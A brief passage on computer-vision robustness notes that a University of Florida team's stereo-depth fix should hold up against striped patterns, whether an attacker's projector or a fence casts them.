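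A defence that targets a specific weakness can help against both attacks and natural perturbations. For example, the University of Florida team's stereo-depth fix should work whether the stripes come from an attacker's projector or a fence.
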